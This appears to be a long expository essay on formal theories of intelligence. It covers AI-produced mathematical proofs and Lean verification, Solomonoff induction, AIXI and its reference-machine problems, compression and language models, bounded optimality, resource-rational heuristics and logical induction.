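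OpenAI claims that its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the argument and 17 to formalise and verify it. If these figures are right, formalisation took much less time than discovery, whereas for people it has often taken years longer.

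On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. A company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* said that about half of the results appeared without full verification. OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal version could contain errors.

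The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, hypotheses, statements or citations. These 17 manuscripts are only 2% of the total, but their problems were found within a day, so they are little evidence of how many problems remain. The most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, still lacked independent confirmation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

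A proof in Lean would rule out this kind of sign error, because the faulty step would not follow. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the mathematicians' question, or whether the result is new or important. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

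A proof can also be correct without being one that people can learn from. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee about a senior colleague who tried to read one of the October manuscripts, on a problem that had long interested him. He found the manuscript so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee.

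### Finding an idea and checking it

In chess, firefighting and mathematics, experts find options to try mainly by recognizing familiar patterns. Without this recognition, the number of possibilities soon becomes too large to search. If a proof has 15 steps, with 20 possible moves at each, there are 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, sequences to try. Someone whose experience narrows the choice to two plausible moves at each step has only 32,768. Checking a finished proof takes just 15 steps.

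The rules for checking are also much easier to state. The part of Lean that has to be trusted is a small program whose rules of inference fit on a few pages. Proof checking has therefore had a compact theory for about a century. If any part of mathematical thought lacks one, it is the ability to find the ideas.

However, recognising a pattern means judging a new case by its resemblance to old ones, and the resemblance can mislead even experts. In 1919 Pólya considered how many prime factors each whole number has, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to any limit he tried, at least half the numbers had an odd number of factors. The pattern holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails at the next one. Better pattern recognition could not have revealed this failure, since the first 900 million cases all support the pattern. A proof covers every case, including those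 unlike any seen before.

Deduction also makes long arguments possible. If a person has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, a 200-step argument has only a 13% chance of containing no mistake. In practice people do better because they notice when a conclusion looks wrong, but this also depends on recognition and fails on unfamiliar problems. When the steps follow by exact rules, a computer can check 200,000 of them about as reliably as 200.

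The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky co-wrote a paper whose main theorem turned out to be false. Another mathematician, Carlos Simpson, published an argument against the theorem in 1998, some years after the paper was written. Neither side could find the other's mistake, and Voevodsky was not convinced until 2013 that he had been wrong. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants.

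In mathematics, the first premise therefore holds as a claim about how people find and understand ideas, and probably about how they spend most of their time. Deduction is still important, even if people do less of it. AlphaProof's network learned which steps look promising only because Lean had checked millions of its attempts to determine which were proofs.

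## Formal theories of an ideal reasoner

People need to recognise promising ideas because they don't have time to try every possibility. A reasoner with unlimited time could try them all. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory of how such a reasoner would learn from experience. This theory and its extensions are the best-known candidates for a compact theory of intelligence.

### Predicting with every program

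Solomonoff induction treats everything a reasoner has observed as one long string of 0s and 1s. The task is to predict the next bit, and the hypotheses are computer programs that print bits. The method has four steps:

1. List every program for some fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
2. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
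3. Delete every program whose output conflicts with the data.
4. Let the survivors vote. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

Suppose there were only three programs, with lengths invented for illustration:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 000000… |
| B: repeat 01 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010101… |
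| C: repeat 011 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 011011… |

The weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. The first bit is 0, as all three programs predict. For the second bit, A predicts 0 and the others predict 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or about 0.73. The bit is 1, which refutes A. For the third bit, B predicts 0 and C predicts 1. B has twice the weight of C, so the probability of a 0 is 2/3. The bit is 0, which refutes C. Only B remains, and it predicts that the next bit will be 1. In the full theory, infinitely many programs fit any data, so the reasoner never becomes completely certain.

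*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents Solomonoff's method as a compromise between two old principles. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised people to keep every theory that fits the observations, and the medieval philosopher William of Ockham is famous for preferring the simplest. Solomonoff's reasoner keeps every theory that fits but gives simpler ones more weight.

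Counting strings also shows why each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose all 10-bit strings are equally likely, and a program shorter than 10 bits ignores any bits that follow it. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 128 begin with the 3-bit program A, so A gets a weight of 128/1,024, or 1/8. Shorter programs get more weight because more strings begin with them.

Some critics objected that Bayesian accounts of reasoning explain how to weigh hypotheses but not how anyone thinks of them. Solomonoff's reasoner avoids this problem because it starts with every hypothesis that a computer can express. If a scientist invents a new theory to fit old data, the theory already has a weight that it should have been given before the data came in. If the theory merely repeats the data, its program will be about as long as the data, so its weight will be tiny.

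### A limit on mistakes

Suppose a program of K bits generates the data. It survives every deletion, so the total surviving weight can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ. The total starts at no more than 1. If the reasoner always guesses the bit it considers more probable, each wrong guess makes it delete programs that hold at least half the remaining weight. The total can halve at most K times without falling below 2⁻ᴷ, so the reasoner makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence continues. In the example above, B has 5 bits, and the reasoner made one mistake.

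The reasoner doesn't need to know K or anything else about the source. It would eventually learn to predict even a sequence made up of every 74th binary digit of pi. If the data involve chance, as with a biased coin, nobody can avoid mistakes, but Solomonoff proved that the reasoner's probabilities converge on the true ones, provided that a program can calculate the true ones.

However, the bound does not indicate when the mistakes will happen, and it is weak if the source is complicated. If a picture that takes a million bits to describe is repeated forever, the reasoner could make up to about a million mistakes. Nearly all of them would come the first time the picture appears, since a program that has the picture needs only a few more bits to copy it. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a second bound that addresses this, which depends on how much extra information is needed to describe the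 source after seeing the data so far. It quantifies the familiar idea that experience helps to the extent that the future resembles the past.

The theory also has unexpected consequences. The reasoner gives a zero a higher probability after exactly 1,000,000 ones in a row than after 982,093, though both probabilities are negligible. This is because a million is easier to describe, so a program that switches to zero after 1,000,000 ones is shorter than one that switches after 982,093.

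### From prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to a reasoner that acts. He called it AIXI. At each step AIXI performs an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. The programs now take AIXI's actions as input and print observations and rewards, so each program is a possible world. Hutter's definition fits on one line. In slightly simplified notation, the action at step k is

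aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−length of q)

where m is the last step that AIXI cares about. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Choose a possible series of future actions, observations and rewards. Find every program q that would print this future, as well as everything observed so far, in response to AIXI's actions. Add up the weights of these programs.
- Multiply the result by the total reward in that future.
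- Work backwards from step m. The Σ signs add up the results for everything the world might do at each step, and the "max" signs assume that AIXI will then choose the best action.
- Take the action that now has the highest total. That is what "argmax" means.

For example, suppose that AIXI has two levers and that only two programs still fit its observations. In both programs, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever always gives 0 in the shorter program and 1 in the other, which is one bit longer, so the programs have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. With one turn remaining, the right lever has an expected reward of only 0.33, so AIXI pulls the left one. With three turns remaining, it could earn 1.5 by staying with the left lever. If it tries the right lever first, it has a 1/3 chance of earning 3 in total and a 2/3 chance of earning 1, because it would switch to the left lever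 after getting nothing. The average is 1.67, so AIXI tries the right lever. It needs no separate rule for exploration because the formula already includes the value of what it would learn.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) grants that human intelligence might be "messy and unintelligible", but argues that ideal rational behaviour can still have a simple definition, just as repeating the short rule z → z² + c produces an endlessly intricate fractal. He also notes that logic and deduction play no fundamental role in his theory, AIXI. If he is right, AIXI contradicts the third premise of the argument from informal reasoning, that conclusions about human reasoning extend to all intelligence. It also counts against the second premise, since AIXI handles its evidence entirely by plausible inference.

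### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same weights to define how intelligent any agent is. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's description length, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

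The chess computer Deep Blue scores badly because it does well in only one environment, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also plans ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate the benefit of planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for resting. A program that maximizes only the next reward will climb only by accident.

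AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. How well people would do is less clear, because most of the weight belongs to very simple environments and much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggested that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. This makes it doubtful that the formula measures what people usually mean by intelligence. Whether intelligence fits on one scale at all is a separate question.

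### No computer can run it

None of these definitions can be run as a program, even on an arbitrarily fast computer. To find the survivors, a computer would have to determine what every program prints. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually print the right bit or never print at all. A computer can approximate the weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is.

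Solomonoff replied that his theory can serve as a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which nobody can compute in practice either, but which still guided the design of programs that search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. Similarly, quantum electrodynamics is extremely accurate, but the full calculation is infeasible for most molecules, so chemists use approximations to it.

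Researchers have built approximations of AIXI. One, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers only hypotheses that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and it samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple version of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are modest achievements, and restricting the hypotheses so heavily removes most of AIXI's universality. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, also acknowledged that turning the formula for measuring intelligence into a practical test is not straightforward.

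Legg and Hutter thought the definition should not mention computing resources. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. This seems reasonable as a point about the word "intelligence", but Salamon and colleagues asked about *efficient* algorithms, and a theory that ignores how much computation an algorithm needs cannot answer their question.

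### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. For prediction, this matters less as data accumulate. Changing machines changes the limit on mistakes by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. With very little data, the choice can matter a lot, because for any continuation, some machine favours it. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest starting the reasoner with a large body of existing knowledge, such as all of science, so that it never has too little data.

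Hutter described his theory of AIXI as "parameterless", meaning that nobody has to choose any settings, in an abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). Fifteen years after he first published the theory, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of universal Turing machine is such a setting, and that an unlucky choice can permanently ruin AIXI's performance.

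In the lever example, suppose that the reference machine has a very short program for a third world, in which the left lever pays 0.5 but pulling the right one ends all reward forever. If this program has 90% of the weight, trying the right lever with three turns left is worth only 0.17 on average, against 1.5 for staying with the left. Staying with the left is worth more however many turns remain. All three programs agree about the left lever, so pulling it never provides evidence against the third program, and AIXI will pull it on every remaining turn.

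For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that makes AIXI stick to that policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some tiny amount. They called the resulting prior dogmatic. If AIXI sticks to a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and gets the rest wrong, it does worse than someone tossing a coin. The intelligence score has the same weakness, since on some reference machine an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

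They also undermined an earlier argument in AIXI's favour. Hutter had proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But the same is true of every policy, including bad ones, because for each policy some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, added a machine that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

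Nobody has managed to define a natural reference machine, so insisting on one does not yet rule out the dogmatic machine. Requiring short translations to and from some standard machine would not rule it out either. Running the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 7 extra bits if the threshold is a reward of 0.01, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. The requirement also assumes that there is already a standard machine to compare against.

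Another response is to make AIXI explore more than it would by its own calculations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Sooner or later such an agent would try the right lever. But exploration is dangerous when some mistakes are irreversible, and if the threat had been real, the agent would have lost everything. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. Unlike the formula for prediction, which requires almost nothing from outside, the formula for action requires sensible starting beliefs, and nobody has an equally short account of what makes them sensible.

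### A reasoner outside its world

AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate. No program can simulate AIXI, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or another agent just like it. AIXI also assumes that it affects the world only through its chosen actions. Critics give the example of a robot run by AIXI that drops an anvil on its own computer because it cannot represent that the computer produces its choices. A hypothesis can allow for AIXI's observations to stop, which one can interpret as death, but it doesn't identify the object AIXI needs to protect.

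The part of the problem that concerns other agents has a mathematical solution. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein gave their agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even if those programs consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random, which is similar to giving "this sentence is false" a truth value of 0.5. An agent with such an oracle can include other agents of the same kind among its hypotheses.

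*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter also worked on, goes further by describing agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so treat themselves as part of the world they are trying to learn about. An agent that is unsure what it will do can learn about itself from its past behaviour, and can use what it learns to predict others who reason in a similar way. The work suggests that self-reference does not rule out an ideal theory, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it brings the theory no closer to something that could run.

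### Why favour simple worlds?

Legg and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity with an example from intelligence tests. When asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, because the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Test makers count 10 as correct, and hardly anyone objects.

Economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the general principle that simpler environments are more likely to be true. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they write that they know of no serious foundation for it. They note that people disagree about what "simple" means and that the universe contains both simple and complex things. They also question why a scientist should choose one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, since she could report the whole range of predictions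 instead.

This last point does not count against Solomonoff, whose reasoner keeps every hypothesis that fits. The weights also have to shrink for a mathematical reason, which is that there are infinitely many programs but their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Only finitely many programs can have a probability above, say, one in a million, so every program beyond some length must fall below that level. Any reasoner that spreads its beliefs over all programs therefore favours short ones in the long run. It doesn't follow that each extra bit should halve the weight, or that a particular 20-bit program deserves more than a particular 21-bit one.

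A different defence is that simplicity is a good strategy whether or not the world is simple. Dominitz and Manski cite the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who in 2025 defended Occam's razor in machine learning on such grounds. The limit on mistakes supports a similar defence of Solomonoff's weights. It holds for every computable source, though the reasoner makes more mistakes before it catches up if the source is complex.

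This defence works for prediction because a predictor can correct its initial weights as evidence comes in. It doesn't work for the intelligence score, where fixed weights determine how much an agent's success in each environment counts. Someone who prefers to give more weight to complicated environments, such as hospitals, has made no mathematical error. Manski's objection therefore seems mostly right about universal intelligence but much weaker against Solomonoff induction.

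### Is it a theory of thinking?

Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, raised an objection that would remain even if somebody solved all these problems. He imagined a computer that contains only a huge table listing the best action for every series of inputs that could arrive within a million years. He called it Blockhead, after the philosopher Ned Block, who had proposed a similar machine. Blockhead would act like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but nobody would study it to learn how intelligence works, because it only looks things up.

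Ngo argued that Solomonoff's reasoner has the same defect. It works by "simulating every logically possible universe" up to the present, which is a different activity from thinking, even if both give the same answers when computing power is unlimited. He warned that an idealised version of a process may be an entirely different kind of thing from the process itself.

A theorem by Leike and Hutter gives his comparison some support. It shows that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to AIXI if it lists what AIXI would do for enough steps that later rewards count for too little to matter. Even with only two possible observations per step, a table for 300 steps would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot distinguish this table from a reasoner that works out what to do. They did not want it to, because they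 said they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

Unlike Blockhead's table, which is very long and explains nothing, Solomonoff's theory is short and explains why some entries in the table are better than others. Whoever filled in the table would need a standard of correct action, and AIXI is one proposed standard. Similarly, the definition of perfect play in chess explains what a good move is, even though nobody thinks by following it.

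A commenter under Ngo's essay made a related point with the Carnot engine. In the 1820s the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine that turns as much heat into work as possible. Its efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the hot source and the cold surroundings, measured from absolute zero:

efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

With a heat source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, no engine can be more than 50% efficient. A real engine that reaches 30% has achieved 60% of what is possible, and its designers know that a hotter source would raise the limit. Carnot's engine would have to run infinitely slowly, and no real engine looks much like it, but it explains what limits the efficiency of all of them.

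The comparison counters Ngo's claim that an ideal must resemble the real thing to be informative about it. But Carnot's limit is much more useful than a limit on prediction mistakes, because an engineer can calculate it from two measured temperatures. Nobody can calculate the fewest mistakes possible on a given set of data, because that number depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the data, which no program can compute in general.

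Ngo also doubted that people can get useful advice from the ideal. He wrote a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to consider as many far-fetched hypotheses as she can, to calculate her degrees of belief to many decimal places, and to stop testing her theories with predictions, since an ideal reasoner would gain nothing by predicting before it saw the data. Each time, Bob, who defends the ideal, has to tell her to use common sense. Ngo concluded that the good advice people credit to Bayesianism, such as starting from how common something is, is just as sound without the ideal.

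Another commenter offered a counterexample from work on a company's spelling and grammar checker. After years of changes, nobody remembered that the code was combining prior probabilities with evidence, as Bayes' theorem requires. The commenter recognised this and noticed that two exponents in the calculation differed for no good reason. The difference only seemed to help because the programmers had been testing the checker partly on its own training data. Correcting the exponents improved the checker. Knowledge of the ideal therefore helped someone find a fault in a real system, though this is a single anecdote and it supports Bayes' theorem rather than Solomonoff's whole theory.

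### Probability and predicate logic

David Chapman raised a separate objection that does not depend on limited computing power. Enthusiasts often describe probability theory as an extension of logic, in which 1 stands for true, 0 for false and the numbers in between for degrees of belief. Chapman argued that it extends only propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", and not predicate logic, which also deals with "all" and "some".

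"There is a key that opens every lock" implies "every lock has a key that opens it", but not the reverse. Predicate logic explains why by analysing the structure inside each statement. The usual rules of probability treat each statement as a unit. They require the second statement to be at least as probable as the first once the implication is known, but they can't be used to derive the implication.

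Since the 1960s, mathematicians have known how to assign consistent probabilities to all the statements of predicate logic. But a consistent assignment must give probability 1 to every statement that is true by logic alone, and no program can decide which statements those are. Logical induction addresses this problem directly, since it concerns reasoners that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs.

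Solomonoff's theory partly avoids the objection because its hypotheses are programs, and a program can carry out any step of predicate logic. The theory can also represent general statements, such as "All ravens are black", which corresponds to the set of observation sequences with no raven of another colour. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the reasoner becomes ever more confident of this statement if the world never produces a raven of another colour. But they had to reason about the set themselves, because the four steps of Solomonoff induction only predict the next bit and do not prove that one general statement follows from another. Chapman seems right that a theory of learning from data does not automatically include a theory of deduction.

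### Prediction and compression

Solomonoff's theory connects prediction to compression in a way people can test, because predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of p, a standard method, arithmetic coding, can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A letter with a probability of 0.99 takes less than 0.02 bits, while one with a probability of 1/32 takes 5. A better predictor therefore produces a smaller file, and the ideal predictor comes close to the shortest possible description of the data.

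In 1999, well before there were capable language models, this led Matt Mahoney to suggest replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with a test of text compression. As Legg and Hutter explain, a program that compresses dialogue extremely well must be able to predict which replies are likely at each point, so it could also produce them. In 2006 Hutter began offering a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. The best programs at the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people's guesses of the next letter corresponded to about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter were unsure that good compression would easily lead to general ability.

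Developments over the next two decades supported Mahoney's idea. Language models, which learn by predicting text, also acquired many other abilities. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the language model Chinchilla as a compressor. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 8% of its size, or roughly 0.7 bits per character. Although it was trained mainly on text, it also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech more than FLAC, a format designed for audio.

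These figures exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed file together are far larger than the original text. Hutter's prize counts the size of the program for this reason. By that standard, Chinchilla does not provide a short description of Wikipedia, although it can compress any amount of further text without growing.

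In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues measured how many bits per character about 30 publicly available language models needed to compress fresh text, and how well the models did on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95. Someone who took Solomonoff's theory seriously would have expected this. But larger models with more training improve at nearly everything, so the correlation does not show that compression causes the other abilities.

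Also in 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs, which is close to the mixture in Solomonoff's definition, and found that larger networks predicted it better. In 2025, Ming Li and colleagues reported that compressors built on large models could make image, audio and video files roughly half the size of those produced by leading conventional methods.

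Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six definitions of intelligence and rated predictive ability highly, but objected that it leaves out how an agent benefits from its predictions. Recent training methods partly support this objection. Developers now train text-predicting models further by rewarding correct answers, which can greatly improve their mathematics and programming without making them better at predicting ordinary text. The correlation that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be weaker among the newest models.

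## Formal theories of a reasoner with limited time and memory

An ideal reasoner has unlimited computation, so it can weigh every hypothesis. People have to decide with a few seconds and a small working memory, so the best method for them may look nothing like the ideal. Some researchers argue that informal reasoning follows from a simple principle once that principle accounts for the time and memory computation uses. If so, people's hunches and shortcuts are poor evidence against a compact theory of intelligence, because such a theory would predict them.

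### The best program for a given machine

In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this idea precise. They imagined a chess program on an ordinary PC, playing human grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. No program on that computer can always play the best move, so Russell and Subramanian compared programs instead of moves. They called a program bounded-optimal if it is

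l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

where E is the environment and V is the program's average result there, including anything it loses by being slow. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs (the number has about 20 million digits), so at least one of them has the best average result. Bounded optimality is therefore always attainable, unlike perfect play.

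The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational person should take the cost of deliberation into account in each decision. But working out how long to deliberate also takes time and can be harder than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by having a designer or a learning process choose the program before it runs.

In one of their examples, a machine has three rules for making a decision:

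| Rule | Running time | Value of its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Careful | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The machine should run the careful rule if the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, and the medium rule if it is known to be 6 seconds away. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The careful rule then has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the crude rule and then the medium one has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

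They also proved a more general result for a reasoner who doesn't know the deadline. The reasoner can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keep the best answer so far. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as the best program for the actual deadline. To match a program that takes t seconds, the reasoner has to complete a stage of at least t seconds. The first such stage lasts less than 2t, and all the stages up to that point add up to less than 4t.

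This result is short and holds for many tasks, but it assumes we already have the best program for each deadline. Russell and Subramanian could construct such programs for simple tasks like sorting mail, but not for chess. They agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating", so a program that meets a short definition can still be very messy.

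### Heuristics that are worth their cost

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied the idea to people. A heuristic is a simple rule or association that works often on a limited range of cases. According to their principle of resource rationality, the best heuristic for a situation is

h* = argmax [expected value of the result − expected cost of computing it], over all heuristics h that the brain can run

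The cost covers time and mental effort, valued at what the person could have done with them instead. The brain can run only certain operations, such as counting and recalling. Lieder and Griffiths assume it cannot directly apply Bayes' theorem. Evolution, development and learning have already produced reasonably good heuristics for most situations, so people don't have to solve this equation themselves.

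One consequence is that it can be best to think very little. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from evidence that people often seem to decide from one or a few samples. A sample is an imagined outcome, and people imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability given the evidence. If there is a 70% chance of rain, about seven in ten samples contain rain. Someone who relies on a single sample for each prediction will predict rain 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time, whereas someone who always predicts rain will be right 70% of the time.

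But samples take time. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, and the probability that the first is right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She picks the option that most of her samples favor and earns a point for each right choice. Each sample takes 1 second, and carrying out a choice takes 10 seconds.

| Samples per choice | Right choices | Choices per hour | Points per hour |
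|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 327 | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 277 | 194 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 240 | 171 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 32 | 24 |

A full calculation of the probabilities would make her right 75% of the time, but it would beat the single sample only if it took less than about 2.4 seconds. If acting on the choice took 100 seconds, five samples would be best. Vul and colleagues concluded that making many quick decisions, each based on very few samples, may be the best policy over long periods. Lieder and Griffiths add that the best number of samples rises with the stakes. This fits experiments in which people gradually stopped matching the probabilities and chose the better option more consistently as the money at stake increased.

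The calculation assumes that the brain can quickly produce a fair sample, which for some problems is about as hard as calculating the probabilities. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, dropped this assumption and derived a well-known bias called anchoring. For example, people who don't know when George Washington became president often start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and don't move far enough towards the right answer, 1789.

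In the model, a person starts with a guess and considers random adjustments, accepting or rejecting each by a rule that would eventually produce fair samples. Early on, the estimates are still biased towards the starting point, but they may already be good enough. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why stopping early can be best. Suppose a guess is 40 years out and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. Each adjustment carries a time penalty of 2 points, and each year of error carries a penalty of 1 point. A further adjustment is then worthwhile only while the error exceeds 10 years, so it is best to stop after seven adjustments, about 8 years out. If the time penalty doubles, it is best to stop after four, about 16 years out.

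Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this trade-off in an experiment that varied the penalties for time and for error separately. They concluded that people adapt the number of adjustments to come close to the best balance between speed and accuracy. A companion paper, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, explains ten anchoring effects with one model.

Lieder and Griffiths report that people in research on planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took. Their choices matched the bounded-optimal strategy about 55% of the time. People seem to be fairly efficient, but a model that assumes perfect efficiency would often mispredict their next step.

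The approach also makes some progress on the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which beliefs are relevant to a question. In 2015 Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman found that a reasoner with limited resources often does best to consider only the most relevant variables, and no more than three of them. This could explain why people overlook alternative causes more often when they predict an effect than when they diagnose a cause. But it doesn't explain how people find the most relevant variables, and nobody has reduced that step to a short rule.

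### A market in mathematical beliefs

A reasoner with limited time will also be uncertain about mathematics. The laws of probability require certainty about every theorem, proved or not, so they give no guidance on how confident to be in an open conjecture.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI addressed this gap with logical induction. It works like a market:

1. For each mathematical statement, the market offers a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the statement.
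2. Every day, a program that searches for proofs settles some more statements.
3. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell according to the prices. Every program that runs reasonably fast eventually joins the market.
4. Every day, the reasoner sets prices at which the traders' combined orders can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Such prices exist because the rules require orders to change smoothly with the prices. If the traders want to buy a share when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, then at some price in between they want to do neither.

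Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no fast trader can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 5 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who bought 1,000 of these shares would pay $50 and could expect about $100 when somebody worked out the digits. Repeating this would bring unlimited profits, so the price can't stay at 5 cents. The price will settle around 10 cents unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits. Similarly, if a fast program can list theorems of some kind, their prices will approach $1 even if the proofs are too long for anyone to have found them yet.

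The algorithm is much too slow to use. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements under consideration. With 100 statements, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The guarantee also concerns only the long run and gives no bound on how many mistakes the reasoner will make first.

Demski considers logical induction a theory of how a reasoner improves, not of a perfect endpoint. It implies that the reasoner must eventually stop making any systematic mistake that a fast program could detect, but it doesn't specify what probability the reasoner should assign to a conjecture today. Demski contrasts this with AIXItl, a time-limited version of AIXI, which he thinks merely forces an uncomputable definition into a computable form.

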